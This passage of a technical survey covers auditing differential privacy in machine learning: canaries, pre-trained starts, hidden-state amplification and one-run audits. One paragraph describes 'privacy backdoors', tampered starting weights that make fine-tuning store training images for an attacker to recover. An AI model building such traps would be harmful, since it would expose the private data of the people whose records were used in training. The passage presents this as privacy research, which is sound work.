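In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) measured much higher leakage from the final model by starting training from a model that had already learned the task. Jagielski and colleagues had used a fixed random start. DP-SGD's privacy proof holds for any starting parameters, so the auditor may pick the worst ones for privacy.

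They split each dataset in half, trained a model without privacy on one half, and used its parameters to initialize DP-SGD on the other half. For CIFAR-10, they first trained on CIFAR-100. The pre-trained model already fits the ordinary examples well, so their gradients are small. The canary, a blank image, still has a large gradient and dominates the change in the model.

On MNIST, five passes of pre-training cut the average length of the clipped gradients at the first step from 1.00 to 0.51, and the audited epsilon rose from 3.41 to 6.48. The final accuracy was at least 95% with or without pre-training, so the audit doesn't require making the model inaccurate.

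The table compares the two starts for models trained on half of each training set, 30,000 images for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over five audits of 200 models. The last column shows, by calculation, what a perfect attack would typically certify with 200 models and a threshold fixed in advance.

| Provable epsilon | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pre-trained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pre-trained start | Perfect attack, 200 models |
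|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 6.3 |

With 200 models, an audit can hardly detect a provable epsilon of 1 or 2. At 4 and 10, the MNIST results are as high as a perfect attack would normally give. They slightly exceed the last column, probably because Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the threshold on the same scores.

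Malicious starting weights are also a practical threat, because many people fine-tune models downloaded from strangers. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) tampered with a model's weights before the victim fine-tuned it. They set up units that respond to very few inputs. When an input activates such a unit, the update writes that input into the unit's weights and switches the unit off, which preserves the stored input until training ends. Without differential privacy, the attacker could recover whole training images from the finished model.

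A trap of this kind in the starting weights brings DP-SGD close to the worst case in the proof, where a weight changes if and only if the target record is present. Feng and Tramèr report leakage that nearly matches the provable epsilon, even though the attacker sees only the final model. Annamalai and colleagues accept this as the only audit of DP-SGD that is tight without changing the training procedure, but note that it works only for simple logistic regression models. A trainer who relies on a loose provable epsilon, hoping real attacks are weak, should at least get the starting weights from a trusted source.

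### Dataset size, clipping norm and sampling

Smaller datasets gave Annamalai and De Cristofaro higher audited epsilons. At a provable epsilon of 10:

| Training records | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.41 | 7.01 |
| 1,000 | 7.21 | 6.95 |
| Full training half | 6.48 | 4.96 |

The provable epsilon doesn't depend on the number of records here, because every step uses all of them. But the auditor has to detect the canary's gradient in a sum that includes all the others, and those change as the noise alters the model. On MNIST the ordinary gradients are small after pre-training, so adding more records weakens the audit only slightly. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn, so its ordinary gradients probably stay larger and add up to more.

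A large clipping norm C makes an audit with a sample canary looser. The noise is proportional to C, but the length of the canary's gradient depends on training. If that length is 1 and C is 10, the canary shifts the sum by only a tenth of what the proof allows for. A gradient canary avoids this because the attacker can set its length to C.

In the experiments on MNIST, clipping norms of 0.1 and 1 gave tighter audits than a norm of 10. At an epsilon of 1, the model also reached only 85.6% accuracy with a norm of 10, compared with 97.2% with a norm of 1. Few people would train with such a large norm, so its looser audits matter less in practice.

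The biggest limitation of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit is that it puts every record into every step, which makes the Gaussian conversion exact and reduces the computation the audit needs. Most real runs use random batches, and this sampling can provide nearly all of the privacy. The final model then combines updates from steps that used the canary with updates from all the other steps. Annamalai and De Cristofaro say it is still an open question whether anyone can tightly audit such a run from the final model on realistic data.

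Models are easier to audit when only the last layer is fine-tuned. Each audit of this setting used the ClipBKD canary and 1,000 models, fine-tuned from a Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet. At a provable epsilon of 10, the paper reports an audited epsilon of 8.30 in its introduction and 9.33 in its results, and in both places a random initialization gives an almost equally high value. A perfect attack with 1,000 models would typically certify about 8.4, so the higher figure is probably due in part to the choice of threshold. The highest result from five audits exceeded the provable epsilon at three of the four privacy levels, for example 1.37 against 1. The paper attributes this to random variation, not a broken guarantee.

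### Do these results count as tight?

Annamalai and De Cristofaro call their audits "nearly tight". Modi and colleagues agree, and give a bound within about 30% of the provable epsilon as an example of "nearly tight". The bound of 7.21 meets that standard, 6.95 narrowly misses it, and the results on the larger datasets, 6.48 and 4.96, clearly miss it.

The 2025 survey by Annamalai and colleagues, co-written by both of the 2024 paper's authors, is stricter about what counts as tight. It describes audits with a sample canary and only the final model as "still far from tight", and its formal definition requires the audited epsilon to equal the true one. No audit based on a finite number of models can be expected to meet that definition, so it is more useful as a goal than as a test.

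Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the bound with the provable epsilon when the number of models also limits the bound. On MNIST with full batches, the attack looks close to perfect, and more models would probably raise the bound. For CIFAR-10 on the larger dataset, the bound of 4.96 is well below the 6.3 that a perfect attack would give, so the number of models explains only part of the gap to the provable epsilon. Neither result is strong evidence about runs with random batches, and the survey's conclusion about those runs is fair.

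### Testing the model on a different image

Most audits with a sample canary measure the model's error on the canary itself. Yoon, Jeung and No (2024), in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, point out that another image might reveal more. Testing the model on any input is allowed because the privacy guarantee survives post-processing. They train 128 models with a blank image as the canary and 128 without it, then adjust the pixels of a second image to make the two groups' errors on it differ as much as possible.

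At a provable epsilon of 10, with full batches and random initialization, testing on the canary gave a lower bound on epsilon of 4.11 on MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. Testing on the adjusted image raised these bounds to 6.68 and 4.10. An attacker who sees only the models' outputs can't adjust the image directly, so Yoon and colleagues trained copies of the models from those outputs and used the copies to adjust it, which gave a bound of 4.51 on MNIST. When the canary was an ordinary training image, the method raised the MNIST bound from zero to 4.33.

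When they added the pre-trained start, they got 9.9 on MNIST and 9.93 on CIFAR-10, and concluded that the audit was tight. These figures are too high to be plausible. At a provable epsilon of 10 with full batches, the best possible attack with equal error rates makes about 20 errors of each kind among 128 models per group, which would typically give a lower bound of about 6.8. To reach 9.9, the attack can make only about 12 errors of each kind. One audit could do that by luck, but ten audits should not average a bound that high.

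Overfitting probably explains this. Yoon and colleagues used the same 256 models to adjust the image and then to measure the error rates, so the image could fit chance differences between the two groups. The same problem arises when choosing a threshold, but here they had hundreds or thousands of pixels to choose instead of one number. Their other results may be too high for the same reason. Adjusting the image on half of the models and measuring errors on the rest would show whether overfitting is the cause.

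Their results for the unadjusted canary don't have this problem, and they support the 2024 audit. With the pre-trained start, testing on the blank image gave 6.83 on MNIST and 5.31 on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.48 and 4.96 that Annamalai and De Cristofaro found.

A trainer can also make sample canaries less effective. These canaries are usually blank, mislabelled or otherwise odd, and Modi and colleagues remove such examples during training with a filter that scores each training example using only that example and the privately trained model. The provable epsilon stays the same, but the audited epsilon falls to about zero against a wide range of published sample-canary attacks. They say that either the filtered training is more private than the proof shows or the existing attacks miss some of the leakage. They regard gradient canaries as a potential weakness of the filter, but a trainer who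 computes all the gradients and publishes only the final model can rule those out.

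## Does hiding the intermediate models make training more private?

The standard epsilon bounds the leakage to an attacker who sees every intermediate model. In the hidden state setting, the attacker sees only the final model, and audits of runs with random batches usually measure much less leakage than the provable epsilon allows. The proof may be too pessimistic for this setting, in which case trainers could add less noise and keep the same guarantee, or the attacks may be too weak, in which case less noise would expose people's data.

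### How later steps can hide an earlier one

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ. One record is used only in the first step, where it raises θ by 1. Every step adds normal noise with standard deviation 1, and every later step first multiplies θ by a number c. The value of c depends on the shape of the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. In a valley, c is below 1 because each step moves θ part of the way towards the bottom. On a straight slope, c is 1 because each step moves θ by the same amount whatever its value, and the attacker can subtract that amount. On a hilltop, c is above 1 because each step moves θ further from the top.

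Now compare training with and without the record. After k later steps, the expected values of θ differ by c^k, and the noise has a variance of 1 + c² + … + c^(2k). For an attacker who sees only the final θ, the Gaussian DP parameter is therefore

μ = c^k / √(1 + c² + … + c^(2k)).

| Later steps | Valley (c = 0.9) | Slope (c = 1) | Hilltop (c = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
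| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

An attacker who saw every model would have μ = 1 in all nine cases, because the first model already contains all the evidence. In the valley and on the slope, noise added in later steps hides that evidence. On the hilltop, each step enlarges the gap and the old noise together, and μ never falls below 0.42.

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved the general version in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*. It requires contractive updates, which never move two models further apart. Gradient steps are contractive if the loss is convex (it never curves downward) and smooth (its gradient changes at a rate of at most β), and the learning rate is at most 2/β.

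For a single pass over n records, one per step, they bound the Rényi privacy loss of the record in position t. With gradients no longer than C and noise of standard deviation σC, the bound at order λ is

ρ = 2λ / (σ²(n + 1 − t)).

The bound on privacy loss for the first of n records is only 1/n of the bound for the last. The order of the records can be fixed and public, whereas amplification by sampling requires secret, random batches. But the last record gets no extra privacy, and an ordinary guarantee has to hold for every record. One remedy Feldman and colleagues propose is to finish training on public data, so that some noisy steps follow every private record.

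### When the privacy loss stops growing

Most training uses each record many times. If the record in the example raised θ by 1 at every step, an attacker who saw every model would have μ = √T after T steps, or 100 after 10,000 steps. With c = 0.9, an attacker who saw only the final model would have μ below 4.36 however many steps training takes, because old contributions shrink as new ones arrive. With c = 1, hiding the intermediate models leaves μ at √T.

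Ye and Shokri (2022) proved in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* that the privacy loss levels off in this way over many passes through the data. Their theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere at no less than some fixed rate m, as a valley with c < 1 does. Logistic regression can meet these conditions if the trainer adds a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex, and limits the length of each input, which makes it smooth. Gradient clipping then applies only to the part of the gradient that comes from the data, not to the penalty.

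The benefit may take many passes over the data to appear. Ye and Shokri show that their bound for shuffled batches is below the standard one after 1/(mη) + n/b passes, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The earlier MNIST example had 100 batches per pass, so it would need more than 100 passes, and the whole run lasted 100. Their bound can fall below the standard one sooner, but a trainer would have to compute it to know.

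Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dropped strong convexity. Their loss is only convex and smooth, but the parameters must stay in a region of diameter D, and the algorithm moves them back after any step that leaves it. Up to a constant factor, the privacy loss grows as in the standard analysis for about

Dn/(ηC)

steps and then stops, where C is the greatest length of a gradient. One record can push two runs apart by about ηC/n per step on average, so this is roughly how long they need to reach opposite ends of the region. After that, only the most recent steps matter. However different the earlier training was, the two models were at most D apart when those steps began, and the noise since then has largely hidden that difference.

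For 60,000 records, a diameter of 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and C = 1, the threshold is six million steps, far more than real runs take. Altschuler and Talwar also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case, hiding the intermediate models in a shorter run reduces the privacy loss by at most a constant factor. With strong convexity, the threshold drops to about 1/(mη) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and many runs could reach that.

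These results may not apply under two common practices, clipping gradients and publishing an average of the models from many steps. Altschuler and Talwar's theorems assume that the loss itself keeps gradients short, and it is an open question whether clipped steps are always contractive for convex losses. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a counterexample showing that publishing an average can lose the privacy gained by hiding the intermediate models. The average includes early models, which lack the noise added in later steps. The standard epsilon still applies to the average, but a smaller epsilon proved for the last model may not.

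### A loss function that stores the evidence

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a tiny difference between two models near a ridge in the loss can send them into different valleys, and training then widens the difference. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed an extreme case of this, a loss function for which the final model reveals as much as all the intermediate ones together.

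The model's only parameter, rounded to the nearest 10, stores the evidence collected so far, and the remainder is the latest noisy sum. Suppose the parameter is 1,231.7, with q = 0.1 and σ = 1. The stored evidence is 1,230, which represents a log-likelihood ratio of 1.23 in favour of the canary being in the dataset. The latest noisy sum is 1.7, which is about e^0.21 times as probable with the canary as without it. The next update therefore adds 210 to the stored evidence and replaces the 1.7 with a new noisy sum, so the parameter becomes 1,440 plus that sum. At the end, the attacker reads off the total evidence, which is the best possible test statistic for someone who watched every step.

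Clipping does not prevent this, because the update comes from many ordinary examples, whose tiny gradients add up to 210. Clipping at C = 1 limits each example's gradient to a norm of 1, so the batch must contain at least 210 of them. Annamalai's dataset had ten billion identical records, all zeros, and a single 1 as the canary.

To check the construction, Annamalai ran DP-SGD 5,000 times on each dataset at provable epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The estimated epsilons matched the provable values, but they have no confidence limits and some were slightly too high, so they are not lower bounds in the usual sense. The argument hardly depends on these estimates, because the construction itself shows where the information goes. It is therefore impossible to prove that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy for every loss function.

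Hiding the intermediate models can still provably improve privacy under some conditions, which need not include convexity. In *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge Even for Non-Convex Losses*, Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) proved, without assuming a convex or smooth loss function, that the privacy loss levels off if the algorithm keeps the parameters in a bounded region. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) still cites this result as the extension to non-convex losses.

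Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved a different bound for bounded regions. It requires the gradient to be Hölder continuous, meaning that the gradients at two points a distance r apart differ by at most a constant times r^s, for some s between 0 and 1. Annamalai's loss doesn't meet this condition, because rounding to the nearest 10 makes the gradient jump.

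A bound that levels off can still be too high to use. In a bounded region, the noise of the last step alone always gives a crude bound, because it partly hides which of two models, at most D apart, the run had reached. For smooth losses and full batches, Chien and Li's formula implies that their bound for very long runs improves on this crude one only if a single step can stretch the distance between two models by a factor of less than about 1.4. They don't claim that neural networks generally satisfy their continuity condition, and they expect the constants to be large when the analysis treats a whole network as a single vector. Their result settles a theoretical question but doesn't yet give a smaller epsilon for training large networks.

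### Gradients fixed before training

Annamalai's loss function is unlike any used in practice. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, used ordinary networks and data and strengthened the canary instead. Their attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training and knows the starting parameters and the batches, but sees only the final model. As in the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues, the canary gradient has size C in one parameter and is zero in all the others. The score is how far that parameter moved during training.

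Every run inserted the canary 250 times, at every step, every fifth step or every 25th step, so runs with less frequent insertions were longer. The provable epsilon is the same in all three cases because the attacker knows which steps used the canary, and the other steps add nothing to the total privacy loss in the standard analysis.

When the canary was in every step, the audit matched the provable epsilon for two image networks on CIFAR-10. A network with only 68 parameters, trained on housing data, was harder to audit because ordinary gradients move each parameter more. To make that audit nearly tight, the attacker had to simulate the training first and pick the parameter that ordinary gradients moved least.

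Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy for a record used at every step. This holds for the networks they tested and for any guarantee meant to cover all losses, but not for strongly convex losses, where the final model can reveal much less than the full sequence of models, as in the valley with c = 0.9.

When the canary was in only every fifth or 25th step, the audit's epsilon was lower than the provable one, and the gap grew as the insertions became rarer. The steps in between add noise to the chosen parameter but no signal. If the canary doesn't affect the ordinary gradients at all, spreading the same insertions over k times as many steps divides μ by √k. Then a provable epsilon of 8 would fall to about 3.1 with the canary in every fifth step and 1.3 with it in every 25th.

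The standard proof cannot rely on this extra noise for protection, because ordinary gradients might change in response to the canary and carry its effect into later steps. To test how strong this effect could be, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker design the loss as well. The canary appears only in the first step. After that, the ordinary gradients push the parameter one way if it is above C/2 and the other way if it is below, which keeps runs that started on different sides apart.

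The outcome depended on the batch size relative to the noise. With large batches, the push overpowered the noise, and the final model revealed as much as the first one had. With small batches, some runs crossed over and the leakage fell, but it levelled off above zero, whereas on a straight slope it would have kept falling towards zero. They take this as strong evidence that hiding the models gives some protection when batches are small. However, the evidence comes from a single attack, and a better-designed loss might leak more.

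The experiment used batches of 1 to 16 examples. Practical runs use batches of hundreds or thousands and noise multipliers between about 1 and 10, well within the range where hiding the intermediate models does not weaken this attack. A proof that hiding them improves privacy in such runs would therefore have to exclude loss functions like this one, in which every ordinary example contributes a gradient of the maximum size in the same direction. Real datasets seem unlikely to behave this way, and Cebere and colleagues doubt that one canary could both produce the required gradients and influence the direction of the other examples' gradients.

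### An estimate for the final model

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, calculate what epsilon would be if the loss were linear, the straight slope of the first example. Gradients then never change, so the final model is just the starting point plus a sum of gradients and noise. The canary enters a random number of steps, which follows a binomial distribution. In units of the clipping norm, the attacker has to distinguish

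Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

where N(0, σ²T) is normal noise with variance σ²T. For linear losses, the epsilon from this comparison is an exact guarantee. For neural networks it is a heuristic.

In the earlier example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the canary enters about 100 steps and the total noise has a standard deviation of 400. The heuristic epsilon is about 0.93, only slightly below the 0.95 from the standard analysis. The gap is much larger when the noise is weak. For the MNIST run with σ = 0.7, the heuristic gives about 2.6, compared with roughly 5.6 from the standard analysis. This is because someone who watches every step can sometimes spot the exact step that used the canary, which is impossible from the total alone.

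If every step uses every record, the heuristic and standard values are identical. Linear losses are then the worst case, which helps explain why full-batch audits that use only the final model can come close to the provable epsilon.

Steinke and colleagues compared the heuristic with audits of an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and of Gemma 2, a language model that they fine-tuned on a set of conversations:

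| Model | Batch size | Standard epsilon | Heuristic epsilon | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches made the standard epsilon much larger but barely changed the heuristic estimate, the audit results or the quality of the models. Steinke and colleagues suggest that the very large batches usually recommended may be unnecessary. If the heuristic is roughly right, smaller batches would save a lot of computation, but anyone who used them today would have to publish the larger epsilon.

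The audits are weak evidence that the heuristic is an upper limit, because they could give values around 2, below the heuristic's 6, even if the true leakage were 10. In one experiment, with 100,000 runs with the canary and 100,000 without, the audit came close to the heuristic. But every other gradient was zero and the canary's gradient was constant, so the loss was in effect linear and the theorem already guaranteed the agreement. On real CIFAR-10 data, the same kind of canary gave much lower values, and malicious images gave higher values than malicious gradients. Cebere and colleagues found that malicious gradients gave higher values than malicious images, and it isn't clear which difference between the two set-ups is responsible.

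Steinke and colleagues also looked for cases in which the heuristic is too low. In one, a regulariser (a penalty that depends only on the parameters) erases the model at every step, so the final model reflects only the last step. That single step can leak more than the heuristic gives for the whole run, because the heuristic sometimes falls as training gets longer. Taking the highest heuristic value over all shorter runs fixes this case but not all others. With three steps, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and a penalty that halves the parameter each time, epsilon is at least 2.274 at δ = 10⁻⁶, while the linear loss gives 2.222 for three steps and 2.182 for one. Across a wide range of settings, epsilon exceeded the heuristic in this way by at most about 3%.

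Larger violations need a loss function that records the training history in the model, as Annamalai's does. In one construction, the model has a separate parameter for each training step. The canary marks the parameter for the current step, and the other examples enlarge the marks they detect and erase the noise elsewhere. The audit of the final model then matched the standard epsilon. Steinke and colleagues consider such cases too contrived to occur in practice. They offer the heuristic as a target for future proofs and attacks, and as a quick way to predict audit results.

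## Can one training run be enough for an audit?

One training run is enough for a valid lower bound on epsilon, but the bound is usually looser than many runs would give. The classic audit needs hundreds of models because each model provides only one trial, in which the canary is either in the data or not. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) get thousands of trials from one model by flipping a separate coin for each of thousands of canaries to decide whether to include it.

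### A coin flip for every canary

The auditor works through these steps:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it joins the training data. The ordinary examples always stay in.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give every canary a score that should be higher if it was in the data.
4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on epsilon.

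An attacker who sees only the final model can score a canary by how much the model's error on it fell during training. An attacker who sees every intermediate model can take the dot product of each update with the canary's clipped gradient and add up the results over the run.

The conversion in step 5 is simplest when δ = 0. If training is (ε, 0)-differentially private and the auditor makes r guesses, the number of correct guesses W satisfies, for every v,

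P[W ≥ v] ≤ P[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

The auditor therefore does no better than someone whose guesses succeed independently, each with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An attacker who starts from even odds about a single record can also reach at most this level of certainty.

The proof avoids the weaker guarantee for changing many records at once by considering the m canaries one at a time. Even if the attacker already knows the first i − 1 coin flips, changing flip i adds or removes only one record, so it changes the probability of getting the trained model by a factor of at most e^ε. This holds after averaging over the later flips. Because the coin was fair, Bayes' rule then puts the odds that canary i was in the data between e^−ε and e^ε. Any guess about that canary is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever the earlier flips were. Applying this bound to each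 guess in turn gives the binomial limit on the number of correct guesses.

This argument does not require the scores to be independent of one another. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had no guarantee of independence when they tested many canaries on each model.

Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are correct. Odds of 9 to 1 would imply an epsilon of ln 9, or 2.20, but some of the correct guesses may be luck. At ε = 1.63, each guess is correct with probability 83.6%, and 90 or more are correct 5% of the time. The audited epsilon is therefore 1.63 at 95% confidence. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would give an audited epsilon of only 3.49.

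With more guesses, the bound can come close to the true epsilon. Steinke and colleagues calculate that if the true epsilon is 4 and 98.2% of 10,000 guesses are correct, the highest rate expected at that epsilon, the bound is 3.87. They also describe a version in which the auditor pairs up the canaries and flips a coin to choose one from each pair. This keeps the dataset the same size, but the bound then applies to the epsilon for replacing a record.

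### Results on CIFAR-10

Steinke and colleagues audited a 16-layer Wide-ResNet with 5,000 gradient canaries, each nonzero for a single, different parameter. The attacker saw every training step. At a provable epsilon of 8, the model reached 76% accuracy with the canaries and 78% without them. The table compares their bounds with those from the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues, which scored every training step with and without a canary.

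| Provable epsilon | One-run audit | Step-by-step audit, direct inequalities | Step-by-step audit, Gaussian conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.2 | – | – |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.37 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.63 | 5.80 |

The one-run audit and the direct inequalities give similar bounds, and neither assumes a shape for the trade-off curve. Most of the step-by-step audit's advantage therefore seems to come from the Gaussian conversion.

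The one-run audit saves little computation over the step-by-step audit, which takes only about as much as two training runs. However, the one-run audit can also detect an error in how the program draws its batches, because the canaries go through the program's own sampling and their scores cover the entire run.

Steinke and colleagues acknowledge that their stated confidence of 95% is too high because they tried several numbers of guesses on the same scores and reported the best result.

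They also audited the final model alone, using ordinary or mislabelled test images as canaries. The bound was low with few canaries because of sampling error, and also low with very many, probably because the model couldn't memorise them all. Adding ordinary training data weakened this audit considerably but made no difference to the audit with gradient canaries.

### Interference between canaries

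If two canaries push the model in the same direction, the auditor sees only their combined effect and can't easily tell which one was present. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show that this can make an audit fail completely. In their example, a procedure takes a list of bits and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. It has no finite epsilon, because anyone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last. But if an auditor chose more than two bits by coin flips, the answer would reveal nothing about any single bit. The auditor would guess correctly only half the time, and the procedure would appear perfectly private.

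A one-run audit can lose tightness because differential privacy protects against an attacker who knows every other record, while the one-run auditor guesses each coin flip without knowing the others. Keinan and colleagues identify two more causes, which remain even with the best possible canaries and guesses. The procedure may expose only a few records badly, while the auditor needs many guesses to reach a useful confidence level. Or it may expose records only in rare runs, and the audited run is probably not one of them. This second problem affects any audit with few runs.

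A proof for δ = 0 shows that a one-run audit can approach the true epsilon only if the number of canaries that leak close to the maximum grows without limit as the auditor adds more. This condition always holds for procedures that process each record separately, but it may fail for DP-SGD, which adds gradients together.

Giving each canary its own parameter removes the interference between gradient canaries but limits their number to the number of parameters. Keinan and colleagues found that letting several canaries share a parameter can help. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters, 100 steps, a sampling rate of 0.1 and a provable epsilon of 2. With 100 guesses, the average bound was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. More canaries gave the auditor more extreme scores to choose from, and up to a point this outweighed the interference. Sharing probably helps small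 models most, since a large network has more parameters than any auditor needs.

In Keinan and colleagues' adaptive version, the guesser learns the true result of each canary's coin flip before moving on to the next canary. The bound remains valid because the proof above holds even if the guesser knows the earlier flips. In a simulation of a single step on the full dataset, the ordinary bound fell once more than five canaries shared a parameter, while the adaptive bound kept rising. They have not yet tested the adaptive version on a realistic training run.

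### Unused scores and the cost of delta

The original audit is not tight even without interference. In a calculation by Steinke and colleagues, the auditor gets a separate noisy score for each of 100,000 canaries, with noise that gives exactly μ = 1. The true epsilon is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the best audited epsilon is 2.68, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

Most of that gap exists before the auditor allows for chance. The guesses are right 95.3% of the time, which implies an epsilon of 3.01. The auditor counts a guess based on an enormous score the same as one that barely passed the threshold, and ignores the other 98,490 scores. An auditor who knew the noise was normal could fit a normal distribution to each group of scores and certify an epsilon of about 4.3 from the same data.

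Making fewer guesses would raise the success rate, but δ would then have a larger effect on the result. Each canary may be completely exposed with probability δ, so with 100,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, an average of one canary per run may be exposed. A procedure could concentrate these failures, exposing 20 canaries at once in 5% of runs. An auditor who wants 95% confidence therefore has to allow for 20 certain successes, which is a large share of the total if only 100 guesses are made.

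The full theorem covers this by adding a term to the probability that is at most 2mδ and usually much smaller. If the 90 correct guesses out of 100 came from 100 canaries, a delta of 10⁻⁵ would hardly change the bound of 1.63. If the auditor had picked those 100 guesses from 100,000 canaries, the bound would be only about 0.4. Steinke and colleagues doubt that real training concentrates its failures like this, but they know of no general way to rule it out. Choosing a smaller delta doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the provable epsilon.

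### Testing a whole trade-off curve

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, test a whole trade-off function instead of a single pair of epsilon and delta. Their method uses the function to bound the probability of k correct guesses, given the probability of k − 1. The pair alone would allow much more accurate guessing than DP-SGD does. At μ = 1, an attacker who must guess for every canary can expect to be right at most 69% of the time, whereas the matching pair, an epsilon of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, would allow about 98.8%. The same number of correct guesses is therefore stronger evidence against the trade-off function than against the pair. As with the Gaussian conversion in multi-run audits, the resulting epsilon depends on which family of trade-off functions the auditor assumes.

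Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, ran both methods on a CIFAR-10 model with a provable epsilon of 8. The original method gave 3.33, and trade-off curves gave 4.70.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats the coin flips as a message and training as a noisy channel. The auditor tries to decode the message, and stronger privacy lets less of it through. Steinke and colleagues had already proved a limit on how much can get through. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the trained model can reveal on average at most 0.16 bits of each canary's one-bit coin flip. A follow-up by Xiang and colleagues, *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), uses the statistics of ranked scores to select the most reliable guesses.

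A better attack also raises the bound. LiRA adjusts for examples that are harder to fit, but doing so takes hundreds of extra models, which would defeat the purpose of a one-run audit. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) instead use quantile regression, which trains a model to predict a chosen percentile of a quantity from an example's features. An attacker can use it to set a separate threshold for each example, such as the score that only 5% of similar non-members would exceed.

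### Designing the canaries

Sample canaries are harder to separate than gradient canaries, because the auditor can't assign each image its own parameter. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by optimising the images with metagradients, which measure how a small change to a training image would affect the finished model. Computing metagradients requires differentiating through the training process. Each update to the images involves training a model on a random selection of the canaries, so designing one set for CIFAR-10 took 96 to 120 hours, which cancels much of the saving from training only once.

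In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) design canaries that strongly affect their own scores but only weakly affect each other's. Their method, IBIS, starts from influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how removing one training example would change the model's score on another. It picks 1,000 training images whose influence on their own scores is large compared with their influence on one another's. It then adjusts the pixels to make the images easier to detect, while penalizing pairs of canaries whose internal representations in the network point in similar directions.

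The penalty cut the measured interference about tenfold, and the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate rose from 11% to 31%. Because the canaries barely interfere, IBIS can keep updating one model instead of retraining for every random selection, and the whole design takes 1.2 hours.

The next table compares four kinds of canary on CIFAR-10 when the auditor sees only the final model. The first column of results is for training without differential privacy. The others give the average audited epsilon over 15 audits of DP-SGD.

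| Canaries | True positive rate, no privacy | Provable epsilon 4 | Provable epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Mislabelled images | 22% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Metagradient canaries | 15% | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| IBIS canaries | 31% | 0.21 | 0.98 |

When the model was trained without differential privacy, even mislabelled images worked better as canaries than the metagradient canaries did. Dagréou and colleagues used a set of metagradient canaries that Boglioni and colleagues had already published, which may not have suited this training recipe. IBIS canaries also dropped to 21% when they were designed without allowing for the recipe's data augmentation, so part of IBIS's lead may come from a better match to the recipe.

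Under DP-SGD, the metagradient and IBIS canaries do about equally well, but the results vary a lot between audits, with a standard deviation of 0.38 for IBIS at a provable epsilon of 10. At a provable epsilon of 4, the differences between all four kinds of canary are no larger than the random variation between audits. Better canaries have made these audits take less computation, but an audited epsilon of 1 is still a very loose lower bound when the provable epsilon is 10.

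Auditing with many training runs is still more powerful. Dagréou and colleagues also tested a single optimised canary in 1,288 training runs without differential privacy. The attack detected it 72% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. Training those models took 167.5 GPU-hours, compared with 0.13 for the one-run audit. The detection rate isn't strictly comparable with that of the one-run audit, because it was measured for one canary across many models rather than for many canaries in one model.

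### Fitting normal distributions to the scores

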